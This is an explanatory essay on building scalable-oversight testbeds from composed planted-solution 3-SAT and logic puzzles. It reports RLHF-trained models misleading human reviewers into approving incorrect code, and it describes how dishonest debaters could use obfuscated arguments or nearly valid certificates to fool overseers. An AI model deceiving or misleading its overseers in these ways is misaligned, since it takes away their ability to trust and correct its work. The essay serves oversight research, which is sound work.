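# Building oversight testbeds with known answers and adjustable difficulty from composed problems

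## What an oversight testbed is and what it must provide

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks whose results the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. An oversight testbed is a set of tasks on which researchers can measure whether a method of scalable oversight works. It has three parts: a task generator, an answer key, and rules about what the overseer may see and do. The overseer is the weaker party and can be a person or a smaller AI model. Experimenters can build such tasks by composition, which means joining many small puzzles with known answers into a single problem too large for the overseer to solve.

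A company might have a model write a program and give a reviewer ten minutes to accept or reject it. The reviewer reads the code, tries a few inputs, and approves it because the outputs look sensible. That may be enough for a short program. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that produces a million lines of very complicated code. People could no longer reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

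The reviewer's verdict also matters because developers train models on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human ratings, fit a reward model that imitates the raters, and then train the language model to score well on it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this can affect reviewers. They recruited ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, gave them ten minutes per program, and let them write tests and run the code. In a pilot, the reviewers had each relied on a couple of simple tests, so the researchers imitated that habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, reviewers approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the share of correct programs barely changed. The reviewers' error rate rose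 from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The measurement problem is that nobody can tell whether oversight worked if nobody knows the right answer. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers' approval rose with training, and anyone who saw only those figures would have called the training a success. The researchers could tell it was not because each of their programming problems came with a full set of tests, 34 on average, that the reviewers did not have.

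Few such tests exist for the tasks that most need oversight. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper considers AI agents that do safety research and must conclude from many experiments whether the next model is safe to deploy. Human approval of that conclusion does not show that it is correct, and deploying the model to find out could be catastrophic. Oversight methods therefore need to be tested on other tasks, where the overseer faces the same difficulty but the experimenter knows the answer.

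### The methods under test

In debate, two models each try to persuade a judge, usually of opposing answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the idea depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater does best by making claims that survive an opponent's scrutiny.

Consultancy is the comparison case, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberate worst case of what RLHF by itself might produce. In the "open" version, the model defends whatever answer it arrived at. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, chose the open version because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it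 is. Consultancy is also the ordinary situation outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with one consultant.

Weak-to-strong training has no argument in it at all. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. Finally they trained the same large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered:

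PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the small model reaches 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model trained on the small one's labels reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. If the large model only copies the small one's errors, the PGR is 0.

Other proposals, such as iterated amplification, assemble the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones. Whatever the method, the experimenter needs to know the correct answers. Otherwise, they can't assign a debater the false side or measure the ceiling used to calculate the PGR.

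An oversight testbed needs a metric as well as an answer key. Most debate experiments report how often the judge reaches the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) objects that this figure can be high even when oversight isn't working, because current language models are mostly truthful. It proposes using the agent score difference instead, which is the reward a model earns by arguing for the true answer minus the reward it earns by arguing for the false one. A judge who believes everything gives the same reward for both, so the difference is zero.

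### Where known answers come from

Experts can supply the known answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the same results from the model that the more capable group would have got. People who cannot code might supervise a coding model, or people fluent in only one of two languages might supervise a translator. The exercise is useful only if the overseers don't see the experts' labels and the labels aren't used in training. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model.

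Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and only then do experts grade the result. In a simplified first trial, existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could work with the model only through chat. On exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection, participants alone scored 57.2%, the model at its best 65.6%, and the two together 75.4%, against an estimated 90% for experts. Despite this gain, participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a real system would not.

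Sandwiching works only while somebody is better at the task than the model. Cotra anticipated this limit and hoped that techniques that had worked for overseers at several levels of ability would keep working once models surpassed the best human. Sandwiching cannot test that hope, though it is a reasonable one.

A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested a cheaper way to make a non-expert: take someone who could do the task and withhold time or facts. Both can be done with *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles. Writers read a whole text, about 5,000 tokens on average, and wrote questions about it. Three or five other people then read the text without a time limit and answered the questions, and their majority answer and the writer's answer together determined the answer key.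 Five more people had 45 seconds with each text. The hard subset is the roughly half of the questions that most of these readers got wrong. Michael and colleagues turned the hard questions into a debate testbed by not letting the judge read the story. The debaters could read all of it and show the judge short quotations, at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

This key is set by majority vote, and the majority can change with a different group of readers. When Pang and colleagues put a sample of the questions to new readers, the new majority matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions but only 89.1% of the hard ones. Collection cost $9.10 per question. A deeper problem is that the judge is limited by not having the text, which is different from being unable to follow an argument. Earlier experiments found that debate helps less once the judge can see the passage, and Elasky and colleagues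 take this as a sign that part of the benefit was evidence retrieval. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman wanted a setting where careful judges with good resources would still need the debaters, and turned to GPQA, a set of science questions that again depends on experts because people with PhD-level training wrote it.

The experimenter can pick the answer first and build the problem around it, which computer scientists call planting a solution. No experts or votes are then needed to establish the answer. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product, which anyone given only the product would have to search for. If the generating program has no bugs, the answer key has no errors, and each additional problem takes almost no extra effort to produce.

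### 3-SAT, and why checking is easier than finding

A convenient source of such problems is 3-SAT. A formula contains variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations, and the task is to set the variables so that every clause holds. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

- a or b or c
- (not a) or b or c
- a or (not b) or c
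- (not a) or (not b) or (not c)

Suppose someone claims that a = true, b = false, c = true is a solution. We can check this by looking at each clause once. The first and third hold because a is true, the second because c is true, and the fourth because b is false. Refuting a wrong claim can be even quicker. If someone proposes making all three variables true, a critic only has to point out that the fourth clause fails.

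Finding a solution can take far more work than checking one. Three variables have eight possible settings, four of which work here. Twenty variables have 1,048,576, and each additional variable doubles the number. Good solving programs do far better than trying every setting, and a computer can handle twenty variables in a fraction of a second, but every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. The work of checking grows only with the number of clauses. A claimed solution therefore serves as a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets someone confirm an answer they could not have found.

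A composed testbed can exploit this by using k formulas of about 20 variables, each with exactly one solution. Each formula is a block and contributes one bit, for instance the value of its first variable. A combining rule turns the k bits into the answer to the whole task. The experimenter planted every solution and so knows every bit. An overseer working by hand could check claimed solutions to one or several blocks but could not solve all k.

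### Five requirements

The block testbed makes it easier to say what any oversight testbed has to provide.

- The experimenter knows the answer. For debate the experimenter also needs a wrong answer that someone can plausibly defend. In the block testbed, flipping one bit may be enough to produce one, depending on the combining rule.
- The overseer cannot reach the answer alone. This needs checking, because people vary. Bowman and colleagues had to drop two of their ten participants, one of whom scored 84% on MMLU unaided while the rest of the group averaged 57%. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for odds before each debate began, and in 91% of debates the judge started between 45% and 55%, which is close to a coin toss.
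- The strong model can reach it. Otherwise a wrong answer shows only that the model is weak. Elasky and colleagues measured this directly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles: in one pairing the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of them alone and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5%. That is a wide gap, though over a third of the puzzles remained beyond the debater too.
- The overseer can check parts. A judge who can verify nothing is left to compare tones of voice. Michael and colleagues' interface highlighted genuine quotations from the story, so a debater could argue about what a passage meant but could not invent one. In the block testbed the clauses do that work.
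- Difficulty moves with a dial. Fixed question sets wear out. When Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks, they found most existing benchmarks either saturated, meaning that models already solved nearly everything, or noisily labelled. With a dial such as k, an experimenter can keep pace with better models and can also find the point at which a given method of oversight begins to fail.

Meeting one of these requirements can make another harder to meet. Raising k makes the answer harder for the overseer to find, and eventually the model can't find it either. Giving the overseer a solving program would make every block easy to check but would also reveal the answer, so the rules about tools matter as much as the formulas.

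Cotra would probably not have counted such a testbed as good practice for alignment. In a 2021 proposal, Cotra favoured fuzzy tasks, such as giving health advice, and set aside those with an exact, computable measure of success. One such task is Go, where the win-or-loss signal is enough to draw out everything a program can do, so how to supervise it is not an open question. A formula checker is just as exact. The experimenter can keep the checker for grading and withhold it from the overseer and from training, much as sandwiching withholds the experts. This answers half of the objection, because it recreates the overseer's ignorance but does not make the task fuzzy. Two competent people will never disagree about whether a clause holds. A reader who replied to Cotra defended toy models in general and complained that the post gave little argument for why work on large models should be worth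 more.

### The request for small-scale settings

One argument for toy models is that they would speed up research by letting more of it happen at small scale. AISI makes this argument in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project. It notes that oversight methods often show a measurable effect only with very large models, and that even with frontier models, researchers have struggled to demonstrate benefits beyond a minimal two-turn exchange. AISI therefore asks for experimental settings that use a small student model but keep the characteristic features of scalable oversight, above all a weak preference signal that a method can amplify until it is good enough to supervise a capable model.

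A companion page, AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, also calls for benchmarks in which the judge does not see everything the model did, as a stand-in for human limits. It also calls for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest model could use obfuscated arguments, whose false step an honest opponent cannot locate efficiently. The agenda has funding. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the Alignment Project's first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million.

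AISI does not specify puzzles, but composed puzzles suit its request well in principle. Block size determines how much skill the student needs, and the number of blocks determines how far the whole task exceeds the overseer's ability. An experimenter could increase that gap by adding blocks while keeping the same small student, provided the student stays accurate over a long run of blocks.

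## Making a small problem with a known answer

Planting gives the experimenter an answer to a block with almost no effort. However, the block may have other answers, and the simplest form of planting does not hide the planted answer well. Most of the work of building a block goes into fixing these two defects.

### Planting a solution in 3-SAT

The simplest procedure has four steps. A literal is a variable or its negation, as it stands in a clause.

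1. Toss a coin for each variable. The results are the hidden assignment.
2. Pick three different variables at random and negate each with probability one half. This gives one of eight sign patterns.
3. If the hidden assignment makes all three literals false, discard the clause and draw again.
4. Repeat until the formula has as many clauses as wanted.

This procedure could have produced the three-variable formula in the previous section, with a = true, b = false, c = true as the hidden assignment. Step 3 would then reject only "(not a) or b or (not c)".

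The rejection reveals information about the hidden assignment. Across the eight sign patterns, a given literal is true four times and false four times, and the rejected pattern is one in which it is false. Each literal in the finished formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment four times in seven, as Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*. Anyone can guess a variable's hidden value by counting whether it appears more often plain or negated.

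Suppose the formula has 4.26 clauses per variable, close to the ratio at which random formulas stop having solutions. Each variable appears about 12.8 times, on average 7.3 times with the sign that agrees with the hidden assignment and 5.5 times with the other. The agreeing sign therefore leads by 1.8 on average, with a standard deviation of √12.8, or about 3.6. Because the average lead is half a standard deviation, the majority sign is right for roughly 70% of the variables. This share rises with more clauses, reaching 90% at about 27 per variable.

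This would be a serious flaw in the block testbed. The block's bit is the value of one variable, so an overseer could get it right seven times in ten by counting signs by hand, without solving the block. A model trained on such blocks could learn to do the same.

### Removing the leak

Jia and colleagues keep the single hidden assignment but stop treating the seven allowed patterns alike. They give a clause with t true literals a weight of q^t, where q is less than 1, so that clauses with several true literals become rarer. To find the right q, take one literal and add up the weights. When it is true, the other two can be anything:

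q(1 + q)² = q + 2q² + q³

When it is false, at least one of the other two must be true:

(1 + q)² − 1 = 2q + q²

The bias vanishes when the two sums are equal. Cancelling terms and dividing by q leaves q² + q = 1, so q is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Jia and colleagues tested these balanced formulas on several solving programs. For zChaff, which searches exhaustively, they were about as hard as random formulas with nothing planted, and far harder than simply planted ones. WalkSAT starts from a random setting and flips one variable at a time. In tests with 50 to 600 variables, its running time grew exponentially with the number of variables on balanced formulas but only polynomially on simply planted ones. All of these programs can easily solve a block of 20 variables, but balancing still prevents anyone from reading the block's bit off the signs.

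With q below 0.618, a variable's literals tend to disagree with the hidden assignment. Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive, and WalkSAT failed on them at only 200 variables. They are useful for benchmarking solvers but make poor blocks for composed problems, because the bias leaks the answer. At q = 0.3 a literal disagrees with the hidden assignment 57.6% of the time, a slightly larger bias than in simple planting, and anyone who notices this can guess each variable's value by taking the opposite of its more common sign.

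### Other rules for drawing clauses

An earlier repair, from *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* by Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, hides both an assignment and its complement, in which every variable has the opposite value. It discards every clause that violates either one. Six patterns remain, and each literal is true in three of them. WalkSAT still solves these formulas in polynomial time, because once a few variables happen to agree with one of the two solutions, their neighbours tend to agree with it too. A more basic objection to using such a formula as a block is that every variable is true in one solution and false in the other, so its value cannot serve as the answer. The experimenter would have to ask a question that has the same answer in both solutions, such as whether the first two variables are equal.

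Balancing single literals also leaves a bias in pairs. In a balanced formula, two literals of the same clause have opposite truth values 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% in a random formula. Quiet planting, which aims to make planted formulas statistically indistinguishable from random ones, can remove this bias too by allowing only clauses with an odd number of true literals.

| Share of clauses with | Simple planting | Balanced (q = 0.618) | Two opposite solutions | Odd number true |
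|---|---|---|---|---|
| one true literal | 42.9% | 57.3% | 50% | 75% |
| two true literals | 42.9% | 35.4% | 50% | 0% |
| three true literals | 14.3% | 7.3% | 0% | 25% |
| **Chance that** | | | | |
| a literal agrees with the hidden assignment | 57.1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| two literals in a clause have opposite values | 57.1% | 61.8% | 66.7% | 50% |

Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, extend the method to several hidden solutions. They also prove a limit for algorithms that work from statistics of the clauses. When a formula has n variables, k literals per clause and a single planted solution, these algorithms cannot efficiently distinguish it from a random formula until it has on the order of n^(k/2) clauses. This result applies to large n and guarantees nothing at 20 variables.

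The odd rule has its own weakness because it turns every clause into an equation. If true is 1, false is 0, and addition is modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0), then "a or b or (not c)" with an odd number of true literals gives a + b + c = 0. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves these XOR formulas. With 20 independent equations, it finds all 20 variables in a few thousand elementary steps. Ahmadi and colleagues note that a little noise mitigates this. The generator could let a few clauses have two true literals, so that some of the equations are false.

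A generator can also set the shares in the table directly. Bearden, Pei and Di Ventra (2020), in *Efficient Solution of Boolean Satisfiability Problems with Digital MemComputing*, used one whose formulas have served in solver competitions. They report that its formulas are hard when between 7.7% and 25% of clauses have three true literals and there are more than 4.25 clauses per variable. However, a formula is hard only relative to the methods that people have tried on it. WalkSAT needed exponentially many steps on these formulas, while the paper's simulation of a physical circuit needed a number that grew only as a power of the formula's size.

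A planted solution is easier to hide in some problems other than 3-SAT. Xu, Boussemart and colleagues recommend Model RB in *A Simple Model to Generate Hard Satisfiable Instances*. Each variable in Model RB has many possible values instead of two, and the number of values grows with the number of variables. Each constraint is a list of forbidden combinations of values. In one of their settings, 20 variables have about 11 values each, and 180 constraints each forbid about 28 of the 121 value pairs for two variables. Below the point where solutions disappear, forcing a solution into such a problem barely changes the expected number of solutions, whereas simple planting in 3-SAT makes that number exponentially larger than in random formulas. In experiments with an exhaustive search and a local search, forced problems were as hard as unforced ones. The drawback for an overseer is that the problems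 are long, with about 5,000 forbidden pairs in the example above.

Hen (2026), in *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization*, multiplies two primes and writes the steps of binary multiplication as clauses. The product is given, the digits of the primes are the unknowns, and the two primes are the answer key. Two leading solvers took about twice as long for each extra bit in the primes, and the median time reached roughly 10,000 seconds at 27 bits. An overseer could check an answer with one multiplication. However, the formulas are bulky, with two four-bit factors needing 168 variables before simplification. If the primes have the same length, swapping them gives a second solution, so the generator must also require the first to be smaller. Anyone who recognises the construction can ignore the clauses and factor the number with ordinary software, which is quick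 at this size.

### Making sure there is only one solution

A clause rules out one eighth of all assignments, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has on average 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions. For 20 variables and 85 clauses, that is about 12. Planting raises the number, because a clause that the hidden assignment satisfies can fail under another assignment only if it contains a variable on which the two differ. Assignments close to the hidden one therefore tend to be solutions too. Using the counting method of Achlioptas and colleagues, the average at this size is about 54 solutions for simple planting and about 23 for the balanced rule.

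The generator adds clauses until the hidden assignment is the only solution. To check for other solutions, it appends one long clause, an "or" of all 20 variables, with each variable negated if the hidden assignment makes it true. Only the hidden assignment violates this clause. If a solver proves that the extended formula has no solution, the original has exactly one. If the solver finds a solution, the generator removes the long clause, adds another planted clause and tries again.

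The solver has to be complete, meaning that it can prove that no solution exists. WalkSAT cannot do this, and Achlioptas and colleagues note that when such a program finds no solution, it is hard to tell whether one exists. A problem with 20 variables is small enough for a program to try every setting.

The last rival solutions usually differ from the hidden assignment in a single variable. Flipping a variable produces another solution unless that variable supplies the only true literal in some clause, so every variable must do this in at least one clause. Under the balanced rule, a given variable does so in about 2.9% of clauses. The expected number of rivals is about five at 100 clauses, 1.2 at 120 and 0.3 at 150, so at least two thirds of blocks have a single solution by 150. Choosing clauses to eliminate the remaining rivals would be faster, but those clauses would no longer follow the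 balanced rule, and the leak could return. The generator should stop as soon as the solution is unique, since *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* reports that formulas with one solution become easier as clauses are added.

The bit is well defined as long as all solutions agree on the first variable, so requiring a unique solution is stricter than necessary. But a unique solution lets the experimenter mark any value a debater claims, for any variable, as right or wrong.

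Knowing that a formula has exactly one solution also lets the overseer verify a bit's claimed value, whether true or false, by checking that a setting with that value satisfies every clause. Without that guarantee, a satisfying setting shows only that the bit can take the claimed value, and the overseer would also need proof that no solution gives it the opposite value.

### Certifying that a formula has no solution

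Proofs that no solution exists are usually much longer than solutions. The standard kind uses resolution, which infers "b or c" from "a or b" and "(not a) or c", because a is either true or false. If a chain of these steps ends in a clause with no literals, the formula contradicts itself. Xu and Li, in *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions*, proved that resolution proofs are long for almost all unsolvable Model RB problems. If each derived clause may be used only once, the length grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also cite an earlier theorem that random 3-SAT formulas have no short resolution proofs in general.

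A testbed built on the question "does this formula have a solution?" would therefore be lopsided. A debater who correctly answers yes could show the overseer a solution, but one who correctly answers no would usually have no proof short enough to show. XOR formulas are an exception, because an unsolvable set of equations always contains some that add up to 0 = 1, and a person can check those equations as a certificate. For example, a + b = 1, b + c = 1 and a + c = 1 add up to 0 = 1.

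The experimenter needs a proof that a machine can read, but it doesn't have to be short. Modern solvers can log their reasoning, commonly in a format called DRAT, and a separate program can check the log, so the experimenter doesn't have to trust the solver. For a 20-variable block, a second program can instead check the answer by trying every setting of the variables.

### Puzzles in words

Logic puzzles offer the same structure in a form that people can read without training. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones, and the solver must work out which characters are knights. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) treats each character as a variable that is true for a knight. If character P states Q, then P and Q must be both true or both false. If Q does not mention P, that condition rules out exactly half of all possibilities. A puzzle with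 n characters and n statements therefore has, very roughly, one solution on average. The paper's generator kept only puzzles with exactly one solution and produced 2,400 of them.

The generator in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) builds an abstract puzzle, then words it by drawing names and picking from 18 sentence templates. In one example with five characters, Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if he is a knave. That cannot be true, so Isabella is a knave. Alexander and David both say she is a knight, so they are knaves. Aurora says David is a knight, so she is a knave too. Zoey is also a knave, because her statement is false if Aurora and Isabella are both knaves. The puzzle has 32 possible answers, but solving it takes only five easy steps. Each step can also be checked separately, which is why *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026)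 uses puzzles with two to eight characters, where a solver can test each statement as a constraint.

Generators of logic-grid puzzles, in which clues settle who owns what or who lives where, usually start from the answer. The generator picks an arrangement, lists many true clues, and then tries removing them one at a time. After each removal, it uses a solver to check whether the solution is still unique. If so, the clue stays out, and otherwise it goes back in.

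Suppose Ann has the cat, Ben the dog and Cal the fish, and the clues are:

1. Ann does not have the dog.
2. Ben does not have the fish.
3. Cal does not have the cat.
4. Ann does not have the fish.

Without clue 1, Ann could have the dog and Ben the cat, so clue 1 stays. Without clue 2, Ben and Cal could swap, so clue 2 stays. Clue 3 can be removed, because clues 1 and 4 already give Ann the cat. With clue 3 gone, clue 4 has to stay. The pruned puzzle has three clues, all necessary. Testing the clues in a different order can leave a different set.

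*PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing puzzles instead. The team encoded 86 puzzles by hand, separating the fixed logic of each from the details that can vary, such as the number of students or the conditions on what they bought. A program draws new details at random, and either Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, or a purpose-built solver computes the answer. To check an encoding, the program fills in the original details and compares the computed answer with the published one. The team made 1,000 variants of each puzzle and removed duplicates by comparing their logic and ignoring names, which left 83,657. The check covers only one choice of details, so an error that appears only with, say, six students would go undetected if the original puzzle had four.

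The text wrapped around a small problem can be elaborate. *EnigmaForge* (2026) scatters its clues over ten fragments of a shipping record and does not state the question, yet each puzzle has exactly one solution. Some puzzles require an outside fact, such as when penicillin was discovered. An overseer who doesn't know that fact is missing information, like the judges who could not read the *QuALITY* stories.

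### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in answer keys are common. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing program over 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, including wrong answers and ambiguous tasks, in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*). A generator avoids the mistakes that individual question writers make, but one error in the generator can spoil every problem it makes at a given setting.

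This happened in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study from Apple that tested language models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat with k seats, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The boat had two seats when there were two or three pairs and three seats when there were more. The models' accuracy fell to zero as N grew. The paper presented this and similar results on the other puzzles as evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning.

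With three seats, however, six or more pairs cannot cross. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) states this result for the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The result carries over because the rule for actors and agents is stricter: wherever an agent is present, every actor there needs their own agent, so actors can never outnumber agents there. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the study had scored these impossible cases as failures of the models, so a model that correctly answered "this cannot be done" would have received a zero.

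Lawsen wrote the comment largely with Claude Opus and, according to The Decoder, later called it a joke full of errors. But the objection to River Crossing does not depend on the rest of the comment. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They maintained that their finding stood, because most models already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

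Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only. The model reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat and had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a three-seat boat. Four seats make the puzzle easy at any size: two complete pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The rerun shows that the original curve from Shojaee and colleagues could not be read as a decline with size, since part of it came from cases with no solution. It does not refute the early failures they saw, because it used a different model.

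The researchers had a program that checked every move, but it could not detect that no correct sequence of moves existed, which a search over all positions would have shown. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 8,192 positions to search. In a debate experiment, the same mistake would be worse than a wrong score, because the experimenter would reward the judge for siding with the dishonest debater. Planting guards against this mistake, because a generator that starts with a solution cannot produce an unsolvable problem unless it has a bug.

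Planting does not guard against text that means something other than the formula behind it. For example, the clue "Ann or Ben has the dog" may or may not allow both to have one. Having two people encode a puzzle separately catches some of these errors, but *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic puzzles, warns that both can misread the text in the same way and so agree on a wrong answer. Its checkers therefore compare concrete situations that an encoding allows with the text, to find missing rules. They also remove one constraint at a time and check whether the text excludes the situations this newly allows, to find rules that the encoder invented. A human expert settles the doubtful cases. A block written directly as clauses does not need these checks.

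### One block of the testbed

The specification of a single block follows from these choices.

- There are 20 variables, x1 to x20, and a fair coin sets the hidden value of each.
- Each clause contains three different variables. Its signs follow the balanced rule with q = 0.618, so one literal is true in 57.3% of clauses, two in 35.4% and all three in 7.3%. The generator discards repeated clauses.
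- The generator begins with 85 clauses and adds more, one at a time, until a complete solver finds no second solution. A separate program confirms this by trying every setting.
- The block's bit is the value of x1, with true as 1 and false as 0.
- The experimenter keeps the hidden assignment and the random seed. The overseer sees the clauses in shuffled order, knows that exactly one setting satisfies them all, and has no solving program.
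- The certificate is the full list of 20 values.

Stopping at a unique solution brings back a little of the leak, because it favours formulas in which every variable supplies the only true literal of some clause. The experimenter should therefore count signs in a large batch of blocks before using them. If the majority sign of x1 predicts the bit noticeably more than half the time, the rule needs adjusting.

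The stopping rule also guarantees that some setting of the variables violates only the last clause, because the formula had at least one other solution before that clause was added. If that setting has the wrong value for x1, a dishonest debater can present it as a certificate with a single flaw. An overseer who reads ten of the 120 clauses at random will miss the flaw eleven times in twelve, but an opponent who has found it only needs to point to that clause.

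## Combining small problems into one large task

A patient overseer can check all 120 or so clauses of a single block, so one block is too small to test an oversight method. Twenty blocks have about 2,400 clauses, which nobody will read in a ten-minute review. To combine the blocks into one task, the experimenter chooses how they depend on each other and which combining rule to use. These choices determine how much one mistake matters and how much of the task the overseer can check separately.

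### Independent blocks

The simplest composition uses unrelated blocks and requires the solver to get every one right. The overseer can check any block without looking at the others. If the solver is right on each block with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all k blocks right with probability p^k. With 20 blocks and 95% accuracy on each, that is about 36%.

The final answer can also be a single bit. Parity, for example, is 1 if an odd number of the blocks' bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One wrong bit changes the parity, and a second wrong bit changes it back. To find how often the parity is right, give each block a score of +1 if the solver got it right and −1 if not. The product of the scores is +1 exactly when the number of errors is even, which is when the final answer is right. A block's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and the averages of independent scores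 multiply, so:

P(parity is right) = (1 + (2p − 1)^k) / 2

For 20 blocks at 95%, this gives (1 + 0.9^20) / 2, or 56%. The solver gets every block right 36% of the time and makes a nonzero even number of errors, which cancel, another 20% of the time. More than a third of its correct final answers therefore include wrong blocks. Guessing would score 50%, and an experimenter needs about 270 tasks before 56% is two standard errors above that. To reach 90% on the parity of 20 blocks, the solver would have to get about 99.4% of blocks right.

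Under the "and" rule, the answer is 1 only if every bit is 1. With 20 random bits this happens about once in a million tasks, so a solver that always answered 0 would look almost perfect. The generator can fix this by setting every bit to 1 in half the tasks and setting one randomly chosen bit to 0 in the other half. When all the bits are 1, any wrong block makes the final answer wrong, and the block-by-block solver is right 36% of the time. When there is a single 0, it fails only if it gets that block wrong and all the others right, which happens 1.9% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 67%.

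Majority tolerates more block errors. With 21 random bits, one wrong block changes the result only if the other 20 split evenly, which happens 18% of the time. A solver with 95% accuracy per block gets the majority right about 88% of the time, and adding more blocks lowers this only to about 86%. Changing the number of blocks is therefore a poor way to adjust difficulty under this rule.

| Combining rule | When a single wrong block changes the result | Accuracy at 95% per block | Blocks to check to confirm the answer |
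|---|---|---|---|
| Report all 20 bits | always | 36% | all 20 |
| Parity of 20 bits | always | 56% | all 20 |
| "And" of 20 bits, balanced | if all other bits are 1 | 67% | one if the answer is 0, all 20 if it is 1 |
| Majority of 21 bits | if the other 20 split evenly | 88% | at least 11 |

The "and" rule also makes one answer much easier to prove than the other. *CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when testing language models on pairs of Java programs. Each pair of programs was built from N pairs of methods. The programs were equivalent if every pair of methods was, and otherwise exactly one pair of methods differed. When the programs differed, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3 were almost always right, even at N = 10. When the programs were equivalent, their accuracy fell from above 97% at N = 1 to 46% and 51% at N = 10. If the models' errors on each pair of methods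 had been independent, accuracy at N = 10 would have been 74% or more.

### When errors are correlated

The formulas fail if errors tend to occur together. Suppose a solver gets every block right on nine tasks out of ten and guesses every bit on the tenth. Its accuracy per block is still 95%, but it gets all 20 blocks right on 90% of tasks and the parity right on 95%.

Another solver might reverse every bit on one task in twenty, perhaps because it reads true as 0. Its accuracy per block is again 95%. Reversing all twenty bits makes an even number of errors, so its parity is always right, and an experimenter who recorded only the parity would think the solver was perfect. Recording the majority would expose the fault, because reversing every bit reverses the vote.

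Earlier errors can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on looking up numbers in a dictionary and keeping a running sum, which requires no planning. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell over the run, and errors already in a model's history led to more errors, regardless of the model's size. Past errors no longer had this effect when models used a thinking mode. When accuracy falls during a run, multiplying the accuracies on single blocks overstates how often the solver will get them all right.

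### Chains

In a chain, the answer to each problem is used in the next, and the last problem gives the final answer. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joins pairs of grade-school word problems this way. In one pair, the answer to the first problem is the number of female unicorns in Scotland, which is 6. The second problem uses that number as the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

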